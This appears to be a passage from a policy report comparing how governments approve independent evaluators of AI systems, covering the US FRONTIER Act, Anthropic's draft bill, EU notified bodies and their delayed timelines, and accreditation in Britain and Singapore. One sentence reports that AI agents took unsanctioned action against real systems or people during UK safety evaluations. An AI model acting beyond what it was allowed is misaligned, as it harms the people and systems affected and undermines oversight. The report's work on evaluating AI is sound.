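A licensed evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). No other arrangement compared here ties an approved evaluator's finding to such a direct power to stop a model.

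The licence also protects evaluators from lawsuits. If a model that a licensed IVO assessed contributes to a catastrophe, injured people or their families can sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they need clear and convincing evidence. By law, an evaluator that followed the rules has not committed wilful misconduct. The protection makes sense as a way to attract evaluators, since few could pay damages for a disaster that killed thousands. But with little fear of lawsuits, evaluators have less reason to be careful, and disciplining them falls mostly to the Under Secretary. Fathom (2026), which developed the IVO model, praised the bill for holding verifiers accountable. It also wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

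Finally, the bill would have GAO report every year on the evaluator market. GAO would count the licensed IVOs, compare their capacity with demand, look for barriers to entry and examine their independence from the industry. A yearly count would give early warning of the kind of shortage that the CMMC programme had no plan for, but that section of the bill does not require the Under Secretary to act on the report.

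### Anthropic's draft without a licence

Anthropic changed its approach to licensing between June and October 2026. Its June policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) called for developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. This would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework recommended standards for evaluators and "exploring a licensing system". It also left room for an agency to penalise a developer afterwards if its evaluator turned out to be unqualified or to have a conflict of interest.

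On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay evaluators if payment did not depend on the result. The department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation, so a federal register could displace audits like those in Illinois.

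Critics objected that the draft bill did not require auditors to be licensed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called licensing "the bare minimum" for stopping a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to offer AI companies the cheapest and least troublesome audits. But he thought the draft handled auditors' access to information better than the FRONTIER Act, and he liked its requirement that developers employ auditors on a continuing basis. The blogger thezvi collected his comments along with harsher ones in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, another critic, thought the bill would leave people less protected from catastrophe than existing law does.

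The criticism about licensing also applies to part of the FRONTIER Act, which lets large developers below the top tier pick unlicensed auditors. Bullock noted that someone who takes safety seriously might still want weaker federal powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse strong rule-making and shutdown powers. A licensing official could similarly withhold licences from evaluators whose reports embarrass the government, or license only friendly ones. Anthropic had some cause for concern, as the government had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But this risk is a reason to limit the licensing official's power, for example by requiring published reasons and a right of appeal, and doesn't show that a register would do the same job as licensing.

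Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs work, replied that the company would make it clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He also promised proposals on requirements for evaluators and said the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi).

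| Arrangement | What the evaluator must show beforehand | Who decides | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Nothing to the state | The developer | There is no approval to lose |
| EU code of practice (for companies that sign) | Expertise, experience, security and a promise of confidentiality | The developer | There is no approval to lose |
| California AB 1405 (law) | Business details, services and a written procedure | The Government Operations Agency | Removal after a confirmed violation |
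| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Competence, and no financial ties to the developer | The developer | There is no approval to lose |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | Independence from the industry and an adequate plan | The Under Secretary | Compulsory revocation on any of six findings |
| Anthropic's October draft (proposal) | Registration, with no licensing standard | The developer chooses among registered evaluators | There is no licence to revoke |

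### Government as the evaluator

A government could avoid approving private evaluators by evaluating AI systems itself. Anthropic's June framework described this as the ideal, and suggested that a government evaluator might eventually replace private ones. The developer would not choose or pay its evaluator, and the government could handle classified information about weapons without passing it to a private firm.

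Government evaluators would still need the skills that private ones lack, and they would have to recruit from the same small pool. They would also face the political pressure that worries critics of a strong licensing authority, and face it more directly, because ministers would employ the people who write the findings. Public ownership doesn't make testing safe either. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people on nineteen occasions in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

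As a compromise, the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a further assessment by a licensed IVO at any time to reproduce an earlier finding, check that a developer had made its fixes or examine a significant change in risk. A government could use this power with a small staff that is good at spotting doubtful reports, without employing enough experts to test every model itself.

### Strict approval and the supply of evaluators

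Licensing raises the minimum quality of evaluators and reduces their number. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how developers and evaluators are matched. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's safeguards have a serious flaw and each evaluator has an independent 70% chance of finding it. If an official assigns an evaluator at random, the flaw has a 30% chance of going unnoticed. If the developer can choose from five evaluators and can tell in advance which would miss the flaw, that chance rises to 83% (1 − 0.7^5).

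| How the developer gets its evaluator | Flaw goes unnoticed, unlicensed evaluators (70% detection) | Flaw goes unnoticed, licensed evaluators (90% detection) |
|---|---|---|
| Official assigns one at random | 30% | 10% |
| Developer picks from two | 51% | 19% |
| Developer picks from five | 83% | 41% |

Licensing helps in every row. Yet a developer that can choose among five licensed evaluators is more likely to escape notice than one that is randomly assigned an unlicensed evaluator. The true differences are probably smaller, because real developers know less about evaluators' weaknesses than the table assumes, and evaluators that use the same methods will often miss the same flaws. But a licence alone won't prevent the race to the bottom that Bullock fears, because licensed evaluators can still compete to be lenient. Anthropic's June framework proposed a better approach, in which government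 agencies would rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases.

A developer with fewer evaluators to choose from has fewer chances to find a lenient one. But if there are too few, developers must wait for evaluations, and each evaluator can raise its prices and has less reason to improve its methods.

Compulsory assessment adds to the pressure for leniency. A company that hires an evaluator voluntarily usually wants to persuade someone, such as a large customer, so it has some reason to pay for a credible report. A company that hires one because the law requires it may want only the cheapest report the law will accept. Regulators will find it hard to tell that report from a thorough one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations often fail to measure what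 assessors intend, and that people disagree about the main risks and how they might arise. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to set a legal minimum for each assessment, which would limit how cheap a report could get.

Strict licensing is therefore easiest to justify where there are few developers and a bad assessment could contribute to a disaster, as with the largest frontier developers. For recruitment software, thousands of companies might need an audit, and they would face long queues if only a dozen evaluators could get a licence. Registration with firm conduct rules is a more reasonable start there.

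Subcontracting can also ease the shortage without lowering the standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed IVO could hire a specialist laboratory for part of an assessment but would remain responsible for the whole assessment. A small team with expertise in pathogens would not need its own licence, but would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

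### Accepting approvals from elsewhere

A frontier developer could soon face an audit in Illinois, outside testing under the EU code and, if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, a federal assessment. Governments can reduce the duplication by accepting an evaluator's foreign accreditation, its foreign approval or its finished report.

Accepting accreditation is the simplest option, because the international recognition arrangement already exists and Global ACI offers a model clause that regulators can copy. None of the American laws and bills compared here takes this approach. Under AB 1405, auditors are asked to list their accreditations, but the accreditations have no legal effect. The arrangement would also help only with work that accreditors can already examine, such as certifying AI management systems. It would do little for dangerous-capability tests that lack a settled method.

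A country that accepts foreign approvals lets another government help decide who may work under its law, so it normally needs a formal agreement. Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, evaluators from a country that has such an agreement with the EU may do the work of notified bodies if they meet the EU's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The article covers conformity assessments of high-risk AI systems, not outside tests of general-purpose models.

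Authorities can share finished reports more easily, since each can decide how much weight to give them. Under SB 813, reports written for similar requirements can be reused, but not automatically. According to Mondaq, someone has to compare the requirements and identify any gaps. The comparison would be short for a report written under both Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. Both require a finding on whether the developer substantially complied, an account of any material deviations, an assessment of internal controls, a list of the audit's staff, its methods, and the lead auditor's signature.

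Even a good Illinois audit would not satisfy the EU code, because the auditor attests that a company followed a document, while the code calls for tests of the model itself. Governments that want to accept one another's results must therefore first agree on what evaluators attest to. Work on shared test methods helps with this. NAAIMES (2026), the network of government AI institutes, aims to build internationally recognised approaches to measuring advanced AI, but it does not approve evaluators.

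In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would mostly replace state rules instead of recognising them. States could no longer impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk audits, verification or incident reporting, and the sponsors' summary lists the Illinois law as one target. AB 1405 might survive because it regulates auditors, but a California law that forced frontier developers to host state-approved evaluators probably would not.

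Few other countries have approvals for AI evaluators that a foreign government could accept. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were in binding law, and that four in five of the bodies responsible for governing it had mandates that predated the technology.

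## Setting the dates so that evaluators exist before the duty applies

In 2024 the EU set the requirements for its AI evaluators and decided who approves them and which systems they must check. California and the US Congress have not yet settled all of these points. But on 8 July 2026, 25 days before most of the rules for these systems were due to apply, the EU postponed those rules because the national authorities, technical standards and evaluators were not ready.

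The AI Act's rules cover "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or face recognition, and others because they keep a product such as a medical device safe. Their developers must manage risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible, among other duties. For some systems, a notified body has to confirm that developers have met these duties before they can sell the system.

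### How an evaluator becomes a notified body

The procedure is in Articles 28 to 39 of the AI Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces these articles with the latest changes marked.

1. Each member state names a notifying authority to assess, designate and monitor evaluators.
2. The evaluator applies to the authority in its own country and lists the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. It attaches a certificate from the national accreditation body if it has one. If not, it must send documents that prove the same things.
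3. If the evaluator meets the requirements, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. They have two weeks to object if the evaluator is accredited, and two months if it relied on other documents. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the country and the evaluator, then decides.
5. If nobody objects, the evaluator may start work as a notified body. The Commission gives it a number and adds it to a public list.
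6. The Commission must investigate later doubts about a body's competence. It can ask the member state to suspend or withdraw the designation, and can do so itself if the state fails to act.

Accreditation is optional, and it shortens the objection period by only about six weeks. It mainly benefits the notifying authority, which can rely on the accreditor's examination.

Most of the requirements in Article 31 are about conduct and staff. A notified body must be independent of the developer, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the developer's competitors. AEF-1 is less strict on competitors and would let one control the evaluator. A notified body may not do consultancy work that could compromise its judgement. It must also have liability insurance and enough permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI.

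An authority can check all of this without an agreed test method, so the EU set minimum requirements for evaluators before it had the standards they would assess against. But many countries had nobody ready to apply those requirements.

### Which systems need one

Far fewer systems need a notified body than the term "high-risk" suggests. Article 43 divides them up as follows.

| System | Who assesses it |
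|---|---|
| Listed uses outside biometrics, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | The developer, always |
| Biometric systems: remote identification, categorisation of people and emotion recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions | The same, except that a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place |
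| Products such as medical devices, lifts and toys that rely on AI for safety | Whoever the product law requires |

Common specifications are rules that the Commission may write if the European standards organisations fail to deliver suitable standards. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. A manufacturer with a high-risk AI system can use that option only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems.

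When standards are late, notified bodies have to work from the general wording of the law, and more developers need a notified body. Without any standards, every company selling a biometric system has to hire one, even if it could otherwise have assessed itself.

The thousands of businesses that make recruitment software do not have to queue for a notified body. The Commission can require them to use one by delegated act, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have the capacity.

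Developers normally choose their own notified body. But if a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, as a chatbot company might do with an emotion-recognition tool, the Commission appoints the notified body for any outside assessment the system needs. The company pays the notified body, but having the Commission choose it makes it harder to shop for a lenient evaluator.

### What was missing in the summer of 2026

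EU member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had announced nothing, and others had announced a choice without putting it into law, so evaluators in those countries had nowhere to apply.

The authorities also lacked instructions. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, available on IPEX, listed guidelines on designating evaluators among those the Commission still planned to write. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries were late in appointing the authorities that approve evaluators of medical devices with AI.

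*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reported that the Commission's consultations also found late designation of authorities and evaluators, and that high-risk systems still had no harmonised standards or compliance tools.

A developer can comply with a legal duty without a harmonised standard, although doing so will cost more and the developer will be less sure it has succeeded. But a company that needs a certificate cannot legally sell its system if no notified body exists to issue one. Most of the listed uses never need a certificate, so a shortage of notified bodies was no reason to postpone their developers' duties. Only the missing standards and authorities could justify delaying those duties.

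### What the July regulation changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), delayed the duties for listed uses, including biometrics, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in products by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

#### Evaluators already approved under product laws

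Notified bodies for products such as medical devices may assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, if their approval under product law already covered four of the Act's requirements: independence, no involvement in designing or selling AI systems, professional competence, and enough staff with relevant AI knowledge. The last is probably the hardest to show, because a country approving a body to check lifts had little reason to ask whether its staff understood machine learning.

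These bodies must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The regulation is unclear about whether they can carry out assessments after that date while they wait for a decision. Its preamble describes a power that lasts 18 months, which would run out on 28 January 2028, six months before the duty for products begins. The article sets only a deadline for applying. If authorities follow the preamble, a body still waiting for designation in August 2028 could not assess anything, even though manufacturers would then need its assessments. The Commission could prevent this by confirming that the power continues while an application is pending.

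#### One application instead of two

An evaluator that wants approval under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and go through one assessment. Existing notified bodies can use the same route, and a body approved under several product laws has to apply under the AI Act only once. But this works only where the product law provides for a joint procedure, so part of the simplification depends on changes to other laws.

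The regulation also added a list of codes that define what each body may assess. Eleven codes cover types of product, three cover biometric systems and eight cover kinds of technology, including one for generative AI and one for emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body approved for systems that process images may therefore be unable to assess systems that process speech.

#### Fewer systems to assess

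The regulation also reduced demand for evaluators. It took machinery out of the Act's direct scope, leaving AI requirements for machinery to be added under the machinery law. It clarified that an AI feature used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, although developers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a company sells one unit of a model before the duty begins, it can keep selling identical units without a certificate. This prevents a rush of applications for old products, but it rewards companies for launching a system just before that date. Each postponement increases the number of systems that enter the market under this exemption.

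### The argument over tying the date to standards

The Commission had proposed flexible dates. The duties would have applied to listed uses six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and to products 12 months after. Without that confirmation, they would have applied on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Niestadt records that SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates linked to standards, and telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, preferred fixed dates. The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay itself.

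The link to standards would have postponed the main high-risk duties. In a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of making the Act easier to implement but were concerned about this delay. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

The argument against delaying duties until standards are finished is that people need protection from faulty face-recognition systems in the meantime. Companies that must comply also help write the standards, so tying the date to the standards gives them a reason to work slowly. The counterargument is that vague duties lead developers to interpret the law differently, and small companies find it hardest to pay for legal advice. That is a good reason to delay fines for honest mistakes, but a weaker one for delaying duties that developers can understand from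 the law itself, such as keeping records.

The legislators chose fixed dates, the latest in the Commission's proposal. This gave developers certainty, and slow work on standards can no longer change the dates without a new law. But the duties also can't start earlier if the standards are ready sooner. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties for listed uses would have applied from 1 September under the flexible rule, three months before the fixed date.

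The notified bodies doubted that even the later dates were realistic. In May 2026 their association, Team-NB, wrote that almost two years that could have been spent setting up designation had passed "largely unused". It expected that countries could start designating bodies in early 2027 if legislators acted quickly, which would leave less than two years to approve the bodies and assess the devices. It predicted bottlenecks and "a failed implementation" for medical devices if current policies continued. Team-NB's members would benefit from a longer deadline and an easier procedure, but its forecast is plausible because the EU was similarly slow to approve the same kind of body under the medical device regulation.

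### Where things stand in December 2026

The standards organisations are still working on the standards. The July regulation's preamble gave late standards as a reason for the new dates, but the regulation also added to the organisations' workload by ordering a further request for standards that would cover the AI Act and product laws together. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the organisations develop standards. Even a finished standard creates no presumption of compliance until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

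Probably no bodies, or very few, have been designated under the AI Act, since Team-NB did not expect designation to start before early 2027. The Commission's public list gives the exact number. On the six-stage scale for approval schemes, the AI Act has reached stage two, with final criteria in Article 31. Stage three requires authorities that accept applications. Some existing product bodies can use the transitional power, but it does not cover stand-alone biometric systems, for which the duty applies earlier.

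The Commission also has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the Act with product laws, and until the next day to specify where a product law can replace some of the Act's requirements. A manufacturer that waits for both could have as little as one year left before its duties begin.

### Counting back from the duty date

A legislature can check whether a start date is feasible by working backwards from it. Developers need their certificates on the day the duty begins, so assessments must start early enough to finish by then. Before assessments start, the standards evaluators will use must be published, the evaluators must be accredited, and the objection period must end.

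The table uses favourable figures. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a press release from a company that sells software to these bodies, cites a Commission survey in which 71% of notified bodies said that a medical device certificate takes more than 13 months. The table uses the two-week objection period that applies to accredited bodies. It allows five months for accreditation, which is how long Luxembourg took to approve its first data protection certifier once the criteria were ready.

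| Step | Time allowed | Biometric systems | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty applies | – | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Assessments start | 13 months | 2 November 2026 | 2 July 2027 |
| Country notifies the evaluator | 2 weeks | 19 October 2026 | 18 June 2027 |
| Evaluator applies for accreditation, with standards already published | 5 months | 19 May 2026 | 18 January 2027 |

For evaluators of biometric systems to be ready before the duty applies, the process had to start no later than seven weeks before legislators adopted the new date. For evaluators of products, the deadline to start is about six weeks away. If accreditation takes 16 months, as it did in the British pilot for AI management systems, that deadline passed in February 2026.

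Assessing software may take less than 13 months. According to Conformo.ai, a reviewer spends six to ten weeks on a medical device file, and most of the remaining months are spent waiting for manufacturers to answer questions. If developers arrive with complete files and an assessment takes five months, the latest start date for biometric systems also becomes 18 January 2027. The December 2027 date can therefore be met only if authorities, accreditors, standards organisations and developers all work considerably faster than their counterparts did in earlier schemes.

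The original timetable fails the same test. Countries had to have their authorities in place by 2 August 2025, and the duties for biometric systems were to apply 12 months later. Accreditation, objections and a 13-month assessment together take about 18 and a half months. Even if every country had met its deadline, the timetable could have worked only if assessments had taken about six months. The duties for products were to apply after 24 months, which left some room for delay.

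The steps can overlap. An accreditor can examine an evaluator's independence and staff before the standards are final and check the rest afterward. Developers can prepare their files and reserve a place with an evaluator that is still waiting for approval. A planner should look for these overlaps before asking for a later date, because they shorten the preparation without delaying the protection the duty gives people.

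### Whether there are enough evaluators

Counting back shows when the first certificate could arrive, but not how long the queue will be. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 600 systems need certificates and the EU has 12 notified bodies, each able to complete 20 assessments a year. Together they complete 240 a year, so clearing the queue takes 2.5 years. If the duty begins one year after the bodies are designated, 360 systems have no certificate:

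600 − (12 × 20 × 1) = 360

Assessing all 600 systems in the year before the duty begins would take 30 bodies completing 20 assessments each, or 12 bodies completing 50 each. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that every body starts on the same day and issues certificates at a steady rate from the beginning. If four of the 12 bodies start at once, four after six months and four at the end of the year, they complete 120 assessments at a rate of 20 a year each, and 480 systems are left waiting. If each assessment takes 13 months, no system will have a certificate when the duty begins.

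The total can also hide shortages in particular fields. Suppose 150 of the 600 systems need a body approved for emotion recognition, and only two of the 12 bodies are approved for it. Those two would take 3.75 years to assess the 150 systems, even if they did nothing else.

Harmonised standards can shorten the queue more than extra evaluators can. If standards let half of the 600 developers assess themselves, 300 systems need a notified body and 60 are still waiting after a year. Getting the same result by adding notified bodies would mean going from 12 to 27. The developers that assess themselves would still have to comply with the law, but nobody outside the company would have checked their systems before sale.

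A queue can also continue after the first round of assessments. A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the developer planned the change and described it in the original file. If 40% of the 600 systems needed reassessment each year, and each reassessment took as much work as a first assessment, reassessments would fill all 240 places. AI developers change their products often, so an authority should estimate the reassessment rate before it decides how many evaluators it needs.

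### Three ways to deal with a shortage

#### A fixed later date

The EU's choice, a new fixed date, is the easiest to understand and enforce. Companies can plan for it, and evaluators know when their clients will need them. But setting a new date does not create evaluators. In the example, the date would have to be 2.5 years after designation to clear the queue. If the bodies were designated in June 2027, that would be December 2029, and legislators would probably face demands for another extension if anything went wrong before then.

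The harm from waiting is also hard to judge. The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, which could have compared that saving with the harm to the people the rules were meant to protect.

#### A date triggered by readiness

A trigger prevents a duty from starting when nobody can fulfil it. The Commission's version used the wrong condition for systems that need certificates, because it depended on standards and other compliance tools, not on the number of notified bodies. All the standards could have been ready while the queue for certificates was still 2.5 years long.

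A better trigger would be based on capacity. For example, the duty could begin once approved bodies could assess every waiting system within a year, measured separately for each code. The data protection authorities' concern would still apply, because developers could delay the duty by applying late or sending incomplete files. The duty therefore also needs a latest start date, and an authority without a stake in the outcome should measure capacity.

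#### Temporary self-assessment

The duties could start on time, with developers declaring that they comply until a notified body can check their systems. In the example, the 360 waiting systems would stay on sale while the bodies assessed them over the next 18 months, and the developers would be legally responsible for them.

Self-assessment has a poor record when nobody checks it, as with the US defence contractors. Permission to self-assess should therefore have conditions, as the extension for medical devices did. A developer would qualify only if it signed a contract with a notified body before a set date and gave the national authority its technical file. The permission would expire if the developer caused the delay.

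| Remedy | Illustrative 360 systems on the original duty date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed later date | On sale, with no duty yet | The date can arrive with the queue still there |
| Readiness trigger | On sale, with no duty until capacity is sufficient | Those who benefit from delay may be able to cause it |
| Temporary self-assessment | On sale, with the duty in force but no outside check | Developers may declare compliance falsely, and temporary permission may become permanent |

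Temporary self-assessment is the best of the three for most systems, because it delays only the part that depends on scarce evaluators. It would not have been enough to keep the August 2026 date, since many countries also lacked an authority to inspect the declarations. Those authorities should be in place by December 2027. If notified bodies for biometrics are still scarce then, legislators could keep the duties in force and briefly extend the time for obtaining a certificate. They should make an exception for systems where a mistake could do serious harm before anyone noticed it, such as a tool that identifies people in a crowd. Those systems should wait for an outside assessment, and evaluators should assess them first.

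## Assessing the first applicants

The countdown to the dates when the EU's duties apply allowed five months for accreditation. In that time, an accreditation body has to read the applicant's documents, visit its offices, watch it work, check that it has corrected its mistakes and reach a decision. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, governs the procedure. The first applicants in a new field are the hardest to assess because the accreditor has no earlier cases to compare them with and is often still learning the field itself.

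### The procedure

#### Application and scope

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17011, 2017) requires a formal application that describes the applicant's legal status, its staff and technical resources, its place in any larger company and what it does at each site, including virtual ones. The applicant also proposes a scope. The accreditor then checks whether it has people who can assess that work.

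An accreditor may fail its own review when it takes on AI, because few people can judge a test of a language model, and most of them work for AI companies, evaluators or government institutes. An assessor hired from this group may be a competitor or former colleague of the applicant. The accreditor could reasonably pair an experienced assessor, who knows how to examine an organisation, with a technical expert who has declared any ties to the applicant.

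#### Documents and the office visit

In the document review, assessors compare the applicant's written procedures with each clause of the standard. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reviews the documents of AI management system certifiers using a form, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certifier lists its documents and fills in one column of a checklist, and the assessors fill in the rest. The form has space for two rounds of responses, and requirements from ISO/IEC 42006 appear in red.

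A laboratory's AI test is harder to review on paper because the assessor has to decide whether the evidence for the method is sound, and may need to read test prompts that the laboratory keeps secret.

Assessors then visit the applicant. According to UKAS (2022), they interview managers and users, review records in detail and carry out "vertical" and "horizontal" assessments. A vertical assessment follows one job from the client's request to the final report, and a horizontal one checks a single requirement, such as staff training, across many jobs. ANAB spends two days at the main office of an applicant that certifies people's professional skills.

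An assessor may see little by visiting the office of an AI laboratory that rents its computers and lets its staff work from home. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17011:2017* (2017) notes that ISO/IEC 17011 recognises remote assessment, and a vertical assessment works well over a shared screen. The assessor picks an old report and asks staff to open the logs, find the model version and regrade a few of the replies.

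#### Watching the work

Assessors also watch the applicant work. For a certifier, this means sitting in on an audit of a real client. At an AI testing laboratory, the assessor should ask to watch staff choose prompts, grade borderline replies and decide what to do when something breaks, because these steps require skill, while watching automated prompts go out shows only that the software runs.

A developer may refuse to let an assessor watch the laboratory test an unreleased model, because such a model is among its most valuable secrets. The laboratory could then demonstrate its method on a model that anyone can download. That would show whether the laboratory can run the test, but not how it copes when a developer restricts its access.

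Proficiency testing would normally provide a further check, but it needs enough laboratories. If only two laboratories run a chemistry test and their *E*_n score shows that they disagree, nobody can tell which is wrong. An accreditor could instead build a test item with a known answer. It might write a chatbot-like program that gives a detailed but deliberately useless recipe in reply to 30 of 600 dangerous requests. A competent laboratory should report that the program answered 5% of them. This would test a laboratory's record-keeping and grading, but not its ability to draw bad behaviour out of a real model.

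#### Findings and the decision

Assessors record each requirement the applicant fails to meet as a finding, usually called a nonconformity. At ANAB, the applicant must satisfy the assessors that it has closed every finding before a committee considers the case. The committee provides a check on the assessors, who have spent days with the applicant's staff and may have come to like them.

An applicant can rewrite a complaints procedure in a week, but if assessors find its automated grader unreliable, it may need months to collect new data. The committee may also have to rule on a method when experts disagree about what makes one sound. Narrowing the scope of accreditation to what the evidence supports is easier to defend than approving everything or refusing outright.

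#### Surveillance and reassessment

UKAS works in a four-year cycle, with yearly surveillance visits between full assessments. A laboratory that tests steel may use the same method throughout, but one that tests AI models and revises its test every four months will change it three times between visits and about a dozen times by the next full assessment. If every change needs approval, the laboratory will fall behind the models it tests, but without any approval its accreditation will soon cover a test that no assessor has examined.

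Flexible scopes, which ISO/IEC 17011 allows, are a partial solution. They let an evaluator change its methods within agreed limits. For an AI test, the evaluator might be allowed to replace prompts with others on the same subject, but it would have to notify the accreditor of a new grading model and apply again before testing a new subject. The accreditor can suspend, reduce or withdraw the accreditation of an evaluator that goes beyond the limits.

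### Britain's certifiers of AI management systems

UKAS granted its first accreditation nearly 20 months after its first call for interested certifiers closed, even though the applicants audit against a finished standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

| Date | Stage of the UKAS project |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 published |
| 31 March 2024 | First call for interested certifiers closes |
| July 2024 | Six applications, then eight; UKAS plans to start assessments in the autumn |
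| 30 June 2025 | Second call closes |
| July 2025 | ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for these certifiers, published |
| September 2025 | Seven certifiers near completion, with 12 more in a second group |
| 17 November 2025 | BSI announces the first accreditation |

UKAS named the seven applicants as Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TUV UK, and was then observing audits in the UK, the US, China and India. At least five of them now hold the accreditation. Manufacturing Chemist (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March, and LRQA has announced its own. TUV UK's official list of accredited work, UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), includes AI management systems, as does the schedule for NQA that UKAS (2026) issued on 30 October.

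UKAS learned the field partly from the firms it was judging. It said openly that it took account of the applicants' existing work in deciding how to assess them. UKAS's *Second call for expression of interest* asked certifiers how they worded the scope of their certificates and requested examples to help develop the accreditation. This is sensible in a pilot, since nobody else had the experience, but it could turn the applicants' practices into the standard for later applicants. UKAS guarded against that with an advisory committee, specialists on contract and discussions with other national accreditors.

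The second call also asked each firm how many unaccredited certificates it had already issued, and in which countries. Certifiers can legally sell them, and a buyer in 2025 could easily have mistaken one for an accredited certificate.

Applicants were also free to go elsewhere. Intertek (2025) announced accreditation from the Australian and New Zealand body on 30 July, while UKAS was still assessing the company. This choice helps firms that would otherwise wait in a queue, but it puts pressure on careful accreditors to hurry. Peer evaluation between accreditors is supposed to keep the faster ones from becoming lax, but in a field this new, the peer evaluators may not know much about AI either.

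### Singapore's accredited AI testers

Singapore has gone further than Britain by accrediting firms that test AI applications directly. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. A minister announced on 18 May 2026 that it would launch in the third quarter (The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026)). It opened on 14 October with five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026)).

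The programme grew out of trials in early 2025, when IMDA and the foundation paired 16 specialist testers with 17 companies using generative AI. The trials showed that testing needed human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. An accreditor should therefore give more weight to a firm's people than to its software, and reassess the firm when key staff leave. The work continued in a "sandbox", and GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that 30 AI applications from 14 sectors had been tested since February 2025.

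The AI Verify Foundation set five criteria before the launch:

- technical competence in the specific testing services that the firm claims to offer;
- good standing, with a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore;
- sound finances;
- enough staff and capacity to do the work;
- a declared scope of business that matches what the firm can really do.

The foundation intends accredited firms to work in any industry, such as healthcare, finance, recruitment and public services. It checks their technical competence against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The kit, published in January, covers five main risks, the tests for each and how to interpret the results. Enterprise Singapore said in April that Singapore had also proposed an international standard that builds on the kit. The accreditation and the draft standard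 therefore both rely on guidance from one national agency, which keeps them consistent but increases the risk of lock-in.

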